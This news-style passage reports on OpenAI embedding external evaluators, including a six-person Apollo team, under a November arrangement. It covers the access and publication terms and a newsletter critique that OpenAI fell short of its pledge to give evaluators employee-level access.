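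The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that OpenAI had not kept its promise. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer to give evaluators the same access as employees. Under the November arrangement, each assessor gets only the material its study needs.

Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.
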